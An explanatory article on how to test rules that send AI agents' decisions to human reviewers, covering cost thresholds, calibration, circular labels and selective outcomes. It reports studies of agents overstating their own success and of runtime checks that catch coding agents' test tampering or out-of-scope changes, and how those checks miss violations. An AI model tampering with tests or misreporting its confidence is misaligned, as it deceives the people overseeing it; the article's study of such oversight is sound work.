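# Held-out evaluation and circular validation in testing rules for when AI agents escalate to humans

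## What is an escalation rule, and what does testing one involve?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a series of actions to complete a task with little supervision. An escalation rule sends some of the agent's decisions to a human and lets the agent act on the rest. Companies need such rules wherever an agent can spend money, change records or make commitments on their behalf, because the harm from one wrong action may far outweigh the few minutes a reviewer would spend checking it. Sending every decision to a reviewer would be safe but would remove most of the reason for having the agent.

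OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent. It recommends handing over to a person when the agent exceeds a limit on failed attempts and before high-risk actions such as "authorizing large refunds". OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes how to pause an agent's run before a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, until a person approves or rejects it.

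*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller rule as a formula, in which the agent escalates if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any quantity that a rule checks is a routing signal, and the threshold is the value at which the rule switches between acting and escalating. A developer can read the size of a refund from the claim, but the agent's probability of success has to be estimated, and the estimate may be bad. Most of the research concerns rules that use such estimates, as does the example that follows.

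### The parts of a test

For an agent that settles refund claims, a case is one claim with its order history and the customer's messages. The agent decides whether to pay and states its confidence that the decision is right, say 0.93, and the rule compares that number with the threshold. To grade the rule, a tester also needs a label for each case, which records whether the agent's decision was right or, in some tests, whether the case should have gone to a human. An evaluation criterion then turns the labels and the rule's decisions into a score, such as the total cost of errors and reviews, or a pass mark, such as a requirement that 97% of claims end with the right outcome.

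Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ran a test of this kind on clinical audits. Each of their 750 cases paired a patient's record with a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent returned a verdict and a stated confidence, and the verdict counted as a success if it matched the reference answer. Because the rule routed each case only after the agent had finished it, the researchers could run each agent once, save the results and test any number of thresholds on them.

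Replaying takes little effort, so it is easy to keep trying thresholds until one looks good. Chatrath and colleagues therefore divided the cases at random into two halves of 375. They used one half as a development set, for designing the rule and choosing its parameters. The other half was a held-out set, used only to score the rule and not to make any choices about it. They froze the rule, fixing every parameter, before looking at any held-out result.

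Whether a case is held-out depends on how people have used it. If a team scores its refund rule on held-out claims and moves the threshold because it dislikes the result, those claims become development data, even if the file is still labelled "held-out". The team then needs fresh claims to test the new rule.

### A threshold from costs

Two costs are enough to say where the threshold should be. Suppose that a wrong action costs c_w, that a review costs c_l, and that the agent's action on some case is right with probability p. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)·c_w. If it escalates, the cost is c_l for certain. Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − p)·c_w ≤ c_l, which rearranges to

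p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

In the refund example, an error costs £40 and a review £4, so the agent should act when p is at least 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. If errors cost four times as much as reviews, the threshold would drop to 0.75.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, given fixed and known costs and an accurate p. Their model counts only the reviewer's labour as the cost of escalating, so it assumes that the reviewer gets the case right. Chow's rule of 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates, applies the same idea to a classifier that may decline to answer: if declining costs 0.2 times as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when its most likely class has a probability above 0.8.

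Without a written threshold, the model decides when to escalate by applying its own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often they escalated. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at a stated accuracy of about 53%. The fitted trend suggests that two other models would still have escalated more than half of the time at 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

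The derivation uses the true probability p, but a rule can use only the agent's stated confidence. The two agree if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the claims to which the agent assigns 0.9 confidence are right, and likewise for every other value.

In most published measurements, agents' confidence is far from calibrated. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents attempt 100 software repair tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model review each finished repair and estimate the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73% with GPT-5.2-Codex and 77% with Gemini 3 Pro, but the true success rates were 35% and 22%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred confidence from escalation behaviour and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their results also show that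 an accurate average can hide poor calibration. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but in single conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Overconfidence effectively lowers the threshold in a threshold rule. If the agent overstates every probability by 0.05, a threshold of 0.9 behaves like one of 0.85. The agent then acts on claims that it has a 15% chance of getting wrong, accepting an expected loss of £6 on each to save a £4 review.

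A uniform error of that kind is fairly easy to repair. Anyone with enough recorded outcomes can rescale the confidence, and developers can also train for it: *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its task, and cut the average gap between stated confidence and observed success from 0.42 to below 0.12. (Rescaling and training both learn from outcomes, so they belong to development. A threshold computed from costs alone doesn't make the whole rule independent of data.)

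Poor discrimination is harder to fix than poor calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent that states 0.35 on every task and succeeds on 35% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Kaddour and colleagues found values between 0.51 and 0.58 for the standard review of finished repairs. When they told the GPT reviewer to look for bugs, its confidence fell by about 0.11 on working repairs and 0.12 on broken ones, which improved calibration but barely helped a rule tell the two apart. Across the 16 systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.71.

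### A thousand refund claims

Suppose the refund agent faces 1,000 claims and would settle 100 wrongly if it acted on all of them. Its confidence is calibrated and the threshold is 0.9. The rule escalates 250 claims, including 80 of the 100 the agent would have settled wrongly.

Two rates describe how an escalation rule performs. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of cases needing a human that the rule escalates. If 100 cases need a human and the rule escalates 80 of them, its catch rate is 80%. The review rate is the share of all cases that the rule sends to a human. If it sends 250 of 1,000 cases, its review rate is 25%. Neither rate is much use alone, since a rule that escalates everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a review rate of 100%.

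With perfect reviewers, the total cost is £1,800, made up of £1,000 for the 250 reviews and £800 for the 20 errors that slip through. Acting on everything would cost £4,000 (100 × £40), and so would escalating everything (1,000 × £4). These two costs are equal because the agent's error rate, 10%, happens to equal the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. For the same reason, a rule that escalated 250 claims at random would also cost £4,000, since it would catch about 25 errors and let 75 through, so the whole saving of £2,200 comes from discrimination.

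The example assumes a signal with a higher AUROC than any of the agents above achieved with stated confidence. A calibrated signal must have an AUROC of at least 0.8 to catch 80 of 100 errors while sending only 170 of 900 sound decisions to review.

A company may care about the share of claims that end correctly as well as about money. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the human–AI system, the agent and its reviewers taken together, as

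R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h,

where c is the share of cases that the agent handles alone, a is its success rate on that share, and a_h is the success rate of human review on the rest. Here c is 0.75 and a is 730/750, or about 0.973. With perfect reviewers (a_h = 1), R = 0.73 + 0.25 = 0.98. If reviewers get 90% of the escalated claims right, R = 0.73 + 0.225 = 0.955.

| Policy | Claims reviewed | Cost, a_h = 1 | R, a_h = 1 | Cost, a_h = 0.9 | R, a_h = 0.9 |
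|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 0 | £4,000 | 0.90 | £4,000 | 0.90 |
| Escalate everything | 1,000 | £4,000 | 1.00 | £8,000 | 0.90 |
| Escalate 250 at random | 250 | £4,000 | 0.925 | £5,000 | 0.90 |
| Escalate below 0.9 confidence | 250 | £1,800 | 0.98 | £2,800 | 0.955 |

The formula explains how two agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision. In the clinical audits, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of development cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76% on the held-out cases, with a_h assumed to be 0.9, the rule for GPT-5.4 sent 39.2% of cases to review, while the rule for Sonnet 5, whose confidence better predicted its own mistakes, sent 29.6%.

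### When reviewers make mistakes

The threshold for acting is also lower when reviewers make mistakes. Escalating then costs c_l + (1 − a_h)·c_w, so by the same comparison as before, the agent should act when p ≥ a_h − c_l/c_w. With a_h = 0.9, the refund agent should act from 0.8 upwards, which means the rule in the table is too cautious for its reviewers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, argue more generally that a system able to pass cases to a person should adapt to how good that person is. They add that the expert may have information the model lacks, in which case a review can be worth more than the model's confidence suggests.

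Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, minimise requests for help while limiting how often the agent acts alone when help would have improved its output. They prove that the best policy sets a threshold on the probability that help would improve the output. With perfect reviewers, this is the probability that the agent is wrong, so the agent's confidence is enough to decide when to escalate. With imperfect reviewers, the two probabilities can differ. If a claim depends on a courier's record that neither the agent nor the reviewer can see, the agent's confidence may be very low, but the £4 review still would not improve the output.

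There is field evidence that a_h isn't constant. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers on Alibaba's Taobao platform, some of whom supervised an AI agent. Human takeover preserved service quality when the monitoring software had escalated a chat over a technical problem beyond the agent's ability. It worked less well when the trigger was the customer's frustration. Workers sent fewer messages in those chats, and by the time they stepped in there was often less they could fix. Changing the rule can therefore change how well people handle escalated cases, if it alters which cases reach them or how late. A tester who uses one value of a_h for every threshold is assuming that a_h stays the same when the threshold changes.

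The £4 is also an assumption. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. In that model, the right moment to ask depends on whether the person is free and what the other agents need. If a review delays an urgent one, its cost includes the effect of that delay as well as the reviewer's time.

### Three questions about a good score

Suppose the refund team reports a catch rate of 80% and a cost of £1,800. The arithmetic is right, but the claim that the rule is good could still be flawed in three separate ways.

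The labels should be independent of the rule. If the team recorded "needed a human" for every claim with a confidence below 0.9, the labels restate the rule, and agreement between them is no evidence that the rule works. The test data also should not have helped to choose the rule. If the team tried forty thresholds on these 1,000 claims and reported the best result, the score is probably too high. Finally, the test cases should represent the cases that the conclusion covers. Results on a thousand claims from an ordinary month may be a poor guide to how the rule performs in the weeks after Christmas, or with a newer model.

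A test can pass one of these checks and fail another. Fresh claims don't help if their labels come from the rule. Even if careful auditors label every claim without seeing the agent's confidence, the score will overstate how well a threshold works if the team picked it on those same claims. A team can also avoid both problems but test on cases that are very different from those the agent will handle next month.

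## When do the labels make a test circular?

Validation is circular when the test's labels or evaluation criterion depend on the rule, its parameters or its outputs, so that part of the agreement is built in. Circularity depends on where the labels came from, not on how high the agreement is, because a good rule also agrees with its labels. Suppose a rule escalates a refund claim, and the label records that the agent would have settled it wrongly. The agreement is evidence that the rule works if an auditor found the error by calling the courier, but not if a spreadsheet filled in the label from the rule's own risk score.

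One way to check whether a test is circular is to see if someone could fill in the labels using only what the rule reads or returns. If they could, adding more cases won't make the test less circular.

### A refund rule that scores 100%

The simplest circular test has a short formula. Let g(x) be the routing signal for case x. Here it is a risk score between 0 and 1, which the refund company computes from the size of the claim, the age of the account and the customer's past refunds. The label is 1[g(x) ≥ θ], meaning "should escalate" if the score is at least θ and "safe to act" otherwise. The rule is 1[g(x) ≥ τ], so it escalates from τ upwards. Rule and label can disagree only on claims that score between the two thresholds:

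error = P(min(τ, θ) ≤ g(x) < max(τ, θ)).

As τ approaches θ, the error falls to zero, though if many claims score exactly θ, it may reach zero only when the two thresholds are equal. The formula doesn't include wrong payments or their costs, so the error would be the same even if every claim above θ were harmless and every claim below it were disastrous.

In the earlier example, the agent would settle 100 of 1,000 claims wrongly. Suppose 200 claims have a risk score of 0.7 or more and the team labels all of them "should escalate". A rule with a threshold of 0.7 escalates exactly those 200, so its accuracy and catch rate are both 100% against these labels. If only 60 of the 100 wrong settlements score that high, the rule's catch rate for claims the agent would actually settle wrongly is 60%. With perfect reviewers, the rule costs £800 for reviews and £1,600 for the 40 errors it misses. The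 total is £2,400, compared with £1,800 for the confidence rule in the earlier example.

Circular labels can also rank rules in the wrong order, as the table shows with invented but consistent figures for two other thresholds.

| Rule | Claims reviewed | Agreement with the labels | Wrong settlements caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score of 0.6 or more | 260 | 94% | 75 | £2,040 |
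| Risk score of 0.7 or more | 200 | 100% | 60 | £2,400 |
| Risk score of 0.8 or more | 150 | 95% | 50 | £2,600 |
| Random score, cut at the top 200 | 200 | 100% | about 20 | about £4,000 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would save £360 but reduce agreement by six points. In the last row, the company computes both the labels and the rule from a random number instead of the risk score. Agreement is still perfect, but the rule saves nothing.

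Testing on new cases doesn't fix this. If the team freezes the rule and tests it on 1,000 held-out claims from the next month, it will score 100% again if the same formula labels them. Using 100,000 claims would narrow the confidence interval, but the score still wouldn't measure wrong settlements. Even a change in the mix of customers, which can ruin a rule in practice, wouldn't affect the score, because the error is zero for every distribution of g when τ = θ.

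Many tests are only partly circular. If a share q of the labels copies the rule and the rest record real outcomes, the expected agreement is

q + (1 − q)·a,

where a is the rule's agreement with real outcomes. The 0.7 rule agrees with outcomes on 820 claims: the 60 wrong settlements that it escalates and the 760 sound ones that it leaves alone. If the team investigates a random half of the claims and lets the formula label the others, it will report about 91% instead of 82%.

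### Labels computed from the rule's inputs

Few teams would knowingly grade a rule with its own formula, but this is easier to do by mistake when one group defines the labels and another builds a model without knowing the definition. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, found this mistake in medical and patent data and devised a statistical test for it.

Their medical example is sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, requires an infection followed by a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which adds up points for six organ systems based on thresholds for routine measurements. The liver's points depend only on bilirubin, a substance in the blood. A level up to 1.2 gives 0 points, a level above 11.9 gives 4, and three bands in between give 1, 2 and 3. Hagmann and Riezler cite a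 review of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis. All but one took their labels from consensus rules of this kind, and the standard datasets also contain the measurements the rules use.

Their circularity test looks for a small set of inputs that explains the labels completely. For every combination of inputs, the tester fits a generalised additive model, which predicts the label as a sum of curves, one for each input. The tester then computes each model's D², the share of the variation in the labels that it explains (strictly, the share of deviance, a likelihood measure). A D² of 0 means that the model does no better than a constant guess, and 1 means that it reproduces the labels exactly. The suspect inputs are those in the simplest model with a D² close to 1.

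The tester then fits a model with all the inputs and checks that the curves for the other inputs are flat. Hagmann and Riezler call this nullification. If a formula in one input produced the labels, the other inputs have nothing left to explain, and with enough data their curves shrink to zero. An input that is only a strong predictor leaves some variation in the labels for the others to explain.

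In data from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim, four measurements other than bilirubin explained 26% of the variation in the liver score. Bilirubin alone explained 100%, and the other four added nothing once it was in the model. Hagmann and Riezler then trained a neural network on all 45 measurements in the records. It predicted the liver score correctly for 98.1% of 80,671 test measurements. When they applied the circularity test to the network's predictions, a curve based on bilirubin alone explained 99% of the variation. The network had learned the five-row table that defines the score, and the test data could not reveal this because their labels came from the same table.

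In the patent example, the task was to find earlier patents relevant to a new application, and the labels came from patent citations and family membership. A network that had this information as an input scored 100% on F1, a measure that combines the precision and completeness of a search. Its score fell to 0% when the researchers removed this information by setting those inputs to zero in the test data. A network trained without those inputs scored lower, at 75.9%, but is much more useful.

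A refund team could run the same test on its labels, with the risk score, the agent's confidence and the claim details as inputs. If the risk score alone gave a D² of 1 and the curves for all the other inputs were flat, someone should ask how the labels were made. The labels might be valid, since a label for "the customer was paid twice" may follow exactly from the payment ledger and still record a real loss. The test detects only that a formula fits the labels, so a person has to establish whether the formula stands in for the outcome.

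The method also requires the team to include the defining input, or the parts that make it up, among the candidates. Trying every combination is practical for five inputs but not for 20, which have more than a million combinations. The labels must also follow a formula almost exactly. If an auditor copied the rule's output on some claims and judged the others independently, D² would be well below 1 and the method would miss the copying. Even for the kidney score, which follows a formula, the best model reached only 95%, because some ranges of the measurements had little data.

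In work that Hagmann and Riezler describe, attending physicians recorded each day whether they judged each patient to have sepsis. Their judgements agreed only weakly with labels computed from the Sepsis-3 formula (Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model that reproduced the formula perfectly would therefore often have disagreed with the doctors.

### One number in the prompt and the answer key

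A test designer can also make labels circular by using the same number to set up a case and to grade it. This happened in one part of the study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju that provided the earlier figures on models' thresholds and overconfidence.

The cases came from five datasets of recorded human decisions. Four supplied the main results: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. The fifth, about whom a driverless car should save in an accident, was a side check. In the main set-up, each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction for that kind of case, such as that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, was shown it again in a second turn, and chose to act on it or escalate.

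The comparison of the eight models' thresholds can't be circular, because it describes their behaviour, which nobody marked right or wrong against an answer key. Of the five models not yet mentioned, Qwen3.5-9B switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at a stated accuracy of 56%, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B at 81%, Mistral Small 24B at 85%, GPT-5-nano at 91% and Llama 4 Maverick at 92%.

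When the researchers tried to correct the models' decisions, they used an answer key. Errors cost four times as much as reviews, so the cost-minimising threshold was 75% accuracy. The key counted escalation as correct when accuracy for that kind of case was below the threshold, and acting as correct when it was above. Prompting helped only in some combinations. Qwen3.5-9B's actions matched the key in 62.0% of cases, in 63.9% when the prompt gave the cost ratio, in 61.9% when the model could reason at length, and in 78.8% with both. For GPT-5-mini, the cost ratio and more reasoning together raised the figure from 64.7% to 87.1%.

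The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers. In each answer, they calculated the error rate from the accuracy in the prompt, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. At an accuracy of 70% and a ratio of 4, for instance, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. They trained on hotels, loans and comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model scored 100% on the film dataset, which they had kept out of training.

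This is good evidence that the model learned the procedure and could apply it to a subject it had not seen in training. But the film prompts still stated the accuracy, and the answers came from the same inequality. The held-out domain tested whether the model could find a number in unfamiliar text and do the same arithmetic.

When the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the prompts of two training datasets, the model's score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the template and generated an accuracy figure of its own, typically between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well the model estimates accuracy. The six cost ratios give thresholds of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%, so a guess of 80% leads to acting at the lowest ratio and escalating at the four highest, regardless of the case. Only the ratio of 4, which has the 75% threshold, requires a good estimate, and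 the model scored between 48% and 68% at that ratio.

So the study doesn't establish whether the procedure picks the right cases when an agent has to estimate its own accuracy, as a refund agent does. The answer key is also limited, because it assigns the same correct action to every case of the same kind. If predictions for one group of applicants are 91% accurate, about nine in every hundred are wrong. A model that recognised those nine and escalated them would save money, but each escalation would count as an error under the key. The datasets record what people actually decided, so a tester could instead add up the cost of each policy's reviews and of the wrong predictions it acted on, and compare the totals.

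### Labels shaped by what people already suspect

Labels can also depend on a rule when the people who produce them see its output. If an auditor opens a refund claim and sees a banner reading "risk 0.83, escalated", the banner may influence the verdict. If auditors copied the banner on a random quarter of claims and judged the rest independently, agreement between the rule and the labels would rise from 82% to 86.5%, by the formula for partly circular labels.

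Hospital sepsis alerts are a well-documented example of a related problem: a model's inputs may reflect doctors' suspicions, and doctors may react to the model's output. In 2018, the hospital records software company Epic Systems released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they suspect sepsis. Prasad (2023) discusses this as incorporation bias, which arises when a model's inputs also help to define the outcome.

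In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians recognised it. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. The third time, they kept only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They treated such an order as a sign that a clinician had recognised the illness. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, the order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

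| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

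Not all of the drop is due to the model's use of clinicians' suspicion. The task is also harder early in a stay, when there is less data. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, only information such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUROC also fell between the last two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so more than half of the Epic model's loss might have occurred even without the clinicians' orders. This estimate is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

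Alert times support the same conclusion. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied the same version in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), using 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The median warning time before the onset of sepsis was 0 minutes, and the alert caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and the evidence on it is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised the illness, the range fell to between 0.80 and 0.90. The second version therefore seems to depend little on doctors' orders, however much the first one did.

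The labels in that study still depended partly on what the doctors did. Under Sepsis-3, the researchers counted an infection as suspected only if someone had ordered a culture and the patient had received antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counted as not having it. The alerts were also live, so an alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders might help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy, but they reply that the sepsis rate didn't change after the switch to the new version and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rate could have stayed the same even if the alerts changed which patients received the label, and the earlier period may have included alerts too.

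Running the model without showing clinicians its scores removes that loop. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of the second version across 198,494 hospital encounters. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition the hospitals had used to train it), 0.94 under a definition based on US quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Sepsis-3 gave the highest average precision, a measure of how many flagged patients are true cases, at 0.24 against 0.16 and 0.11. Some of that lead reflects the larger number of patients who meet Sepsis-3, but a hospital that saw only one of the three results would still get an impression of the model that depended on the definition used.

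Dutta and colleagues also repeated the check for whether a model relies on clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not fall when they discarded predictions made after the first culture or antibiotic order. When they discarded those made after the first lactate test, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although average precision rose. In their discussion, they report no significant degradation before clinical recognition, which fits the culture and antibiotic result better than the lactate result.

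A refund team can use both methods by hiding the rule's output from auditors and scoring the rule only on information from before any employee handled the claim. If the risk score rises when a support worker adds a fraud note, the rule may do little more than send claims to a human after a human has already spotted the problem.

### Test cases written by the rule's author

The test cases themselves can make a test circular, because someone who writes both a rule and its test cases tends to include the dangers they thought of when writing the rule. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) is unusual in measuring the size of this effect.

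The paper proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, under which an agent may act only if every mandatory check passes. A failed or unknown check leads to a retry, a refusal or a human review, whatever the other results. The paper compares this contract with a score rule, which adds up weighted risk signals and refuses an action when the sum reaches a threshold. The evaluation applies both to a coding agent's proposed file changes. Both use the same detectors, which look for changes outside the permitted files, for secrets such as passwords, and for tampering with tests.

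Zabolotnii's main test has 174 constructed cases. Half contain planted violations, 63 that require a block and 24 that require human review, and the other half are harmless counterparts. The way each case was built determined its correct answer. The score rule used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, taken from a software vendor's documentation. It admitted 56 of the 63 violations that required a block and all 24 that required review. The final version of the contract admitted none.

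The contract's apparent advantage depends on the score rule's threshold. No single signal can reach 0.6, so the score rule refuses a change only if two detectors fire at once. When the threshold was tuned in hindsight to 0.05, the score rule made the same decision as the contract in every case, including two mistaken refusals of harmless changes. Zabolotnii proves that if each signal is either on or off and each appears alone in some case, the two rules agree everywhere exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At such a threshold, any one signal is enough for a refusal.

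The contract's perfect score also came only after a revision. In the first run on these cases, the contract admitted seven of the 24 violations that needed review. Zabolotnii then extended the detector for test tampering, using general rules instead of patches for individual cases, and the contract admitted none. The paper states that this second result comes from the same cases that had revealed the gaps.

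To test what the detectors would miss in new cases, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex write 124 more. Codex received the policy and a public description of the checks but did not see the code, the earlier cases or any results. The contract admitted 35 of the 79 violations in this set. The tuned score rule admitted the same 35, since no way of combining detectors can catch a violation that none of them flags. A rule that had admitted none of the violations its author wrote thus admitted 44% of those Codex wrote.

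Zabolotnii reviewed the 35 failures and set 19 aside. Two came from a fault in the test set-up, 11 contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six weakened tests in a way the detector was not meant to catch. That leaves 16 admissions among 62 violations, or 26%. The reasons are sensible, but reviewing the failures alone can only improve a score, and the detector's author decided what it was "meant to cover". A company deciding whether to use the contract would probably want the figures from before and after the review, especially as weakened tests do harm whether or not a detector was supposed to catch them.

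The blind cases also still depend on Zabolotnii's policy, since Codex worked from it. The paper acknowledges in its section on circularity that the study doesn't show that the checks are the right ones, because "no independent oracle defines the right gates". The study does show that the checks can be implemented, and it identifies when a score rule would reproduce them.

### When a written policy is the standard

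Much of this criticism does not apply when the policy itself is the standard. If a company requires a person to approve every refund above £200, then "the refund is above £200" is the correct label for whether the agent should have escalated, and nobody needs to investigate how the claim turned out. A test with such labels is a conformance test, which checks whether a system follows a stated rule, not whether the rule is a good one.

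Conformance tests can be very informative if the system could fail them. A system whose rule is one line of code can hardly fail a test whose labels come from the same line. But a language model that reads the £200 policy in its instructions might misread euros as pounds, miss a refund split into two payments, or fail to escalate when a customer insists. Suppose 120 of 500 test claims are above the limit and the agent escalates 114 of them. The 95% escalation rate measures how well the agent follows the policy on these claims, and developers can examine the six it missed to look for the causes.

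The fine-tuning experiment of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju is sound as a conformance test. The untrained model often failed to follow the cost calculation, and the trained model followed it almost without error. Zabolotnii likewise calls 18 hand-written scenarios conformance checks. They test, for example, whether an approval still counts after the proposed change has been altered. The full contract handled all 18 as specified, and a version that used only the current state handled 12, so the scenarios could be used to distinguish a faithful implementation from a faulty one.

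A conformance test checks only whether programs follow the policy, even when the labelling is carefully blinded. In another part of the same study, Zabolotnii froze two separately written programs that implement one policy for merging code. A language model that had seen neither program wrote 24 scenarios with 72 attempted actions, and two further sessions of a model labelled each attempt without seeing the programs' decisions. Both sets of labels and both programs agreed on all 72 attempts. Because the labellers worked from the written policy, this agreement shows only that the programs implement the policy correctly in these scenarios. If the policy allowed a dangerous merge, the labellers and the programs would all have allowed it.

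The refund test supports the statement that the agent escalates 95% of refunds above £200. Saying that it catches 95% of the claims that need a human would require labels from outside the policy, and the figure could be very different. If 70 of the 100 wrong settlements were for less than £200, an agent that followed the policy perfectly and escalated nothing else would catch 30 of them.

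## Where can independent labels and criteria come from?

A label is independent of an escalation rule if someone who knows neither the rule's parameters nor its output could have assigned it. For example, an investigator can assign such a label by calling the courier to ask whether a parcel arrived.

Labels can be more or less independent of the rule they test. The investigator may work for the team that designed the rule, or rely on the same order history that the rule reads, and each link makes it more likely that the rule and the labels share a mistake. Labels usually come from actual outcomes, blinded experts, a written policy that other people apply, or language models acting as judges. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that every type of label can be biased, including physical measurements. It also calls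 for dataset makers to record who chose the labels and how the labels were generated.

### Outcomes that the log leaves out

A realised outcome is what happened after a decision, such as a bank reversing a payment. People can record it without knowing the escalation rule. But outcomes can take weeks to appear, and some errors go unreported. Customers will probably complain if they are wrongly refused, but may not if they are paid twice.

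A larger problem is that the rule affects which outcomes anyone can see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases him. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem when he advised a microlender. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

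In the refund example, suppose outcomes eventually reveal all 20 errors among the 750 claims the agent settles. A person decides the other 250, so the log doesn't show how many of those the agent would have settled wrongly. If that number is x, the rule's catch rate is x/(x + 20), which could be anywhere from 0% to 93%.

The team can still use the log to test a stricter threshold of 0.95. The agent settled the claims that this threshold would newly escalate, so the team can look up what happened to them. But suppose the team wants to test a looser threshold of 0.8, and 100 of the escalated claims have a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. Letting the agent settle them would save £400 in reviews and add between £0 and £4,000 in errors, and the outcomes in the log can't narrow that range. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that the width of the range is proportional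 to the share of cases that the live system blocked and the proposed one would allow. They also show that a randomised trial of two live systems can measure the difference between them exactly, so the company could try 0.8 on a random half of its claims.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for missing outcomes, such as giving extra weight to known cases that resemble the unknown ones, often fail, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. Reweighting settled claims to represent escalated ones fails here because the agent never acts below a confidence of 0.9, so no settled claim can stand in for one at 0.6. The paper instead suggests filling in missing outcomes where experts decide consistently, on the assumption that consistency indicates correctness. This would produce wrong labels if the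 same forged receipt fooled every reviewer.

Even a field experiment may not show how an escalated chat would have ended if the agent had carried on alone. In the Taobao study, the agent handled 11,069 eligible chats under supervision and finished 3,874 of them without escalation. To evaluate the takeovers, Wang and colleagues matched the escalated chats to similar ones that workers in the control group had handled alone. This shows only how escalated chats compared with purely human service.

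### Repairing the estimate with a random audit

Medical researchers know a close relative of this problem as verification bias. Doctors often reserve the definitive test, called the reference standard, for patients whose first test was positive. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. (Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the test clears or, for an escalation rule, the share of sound decisions that it leaves alone.)

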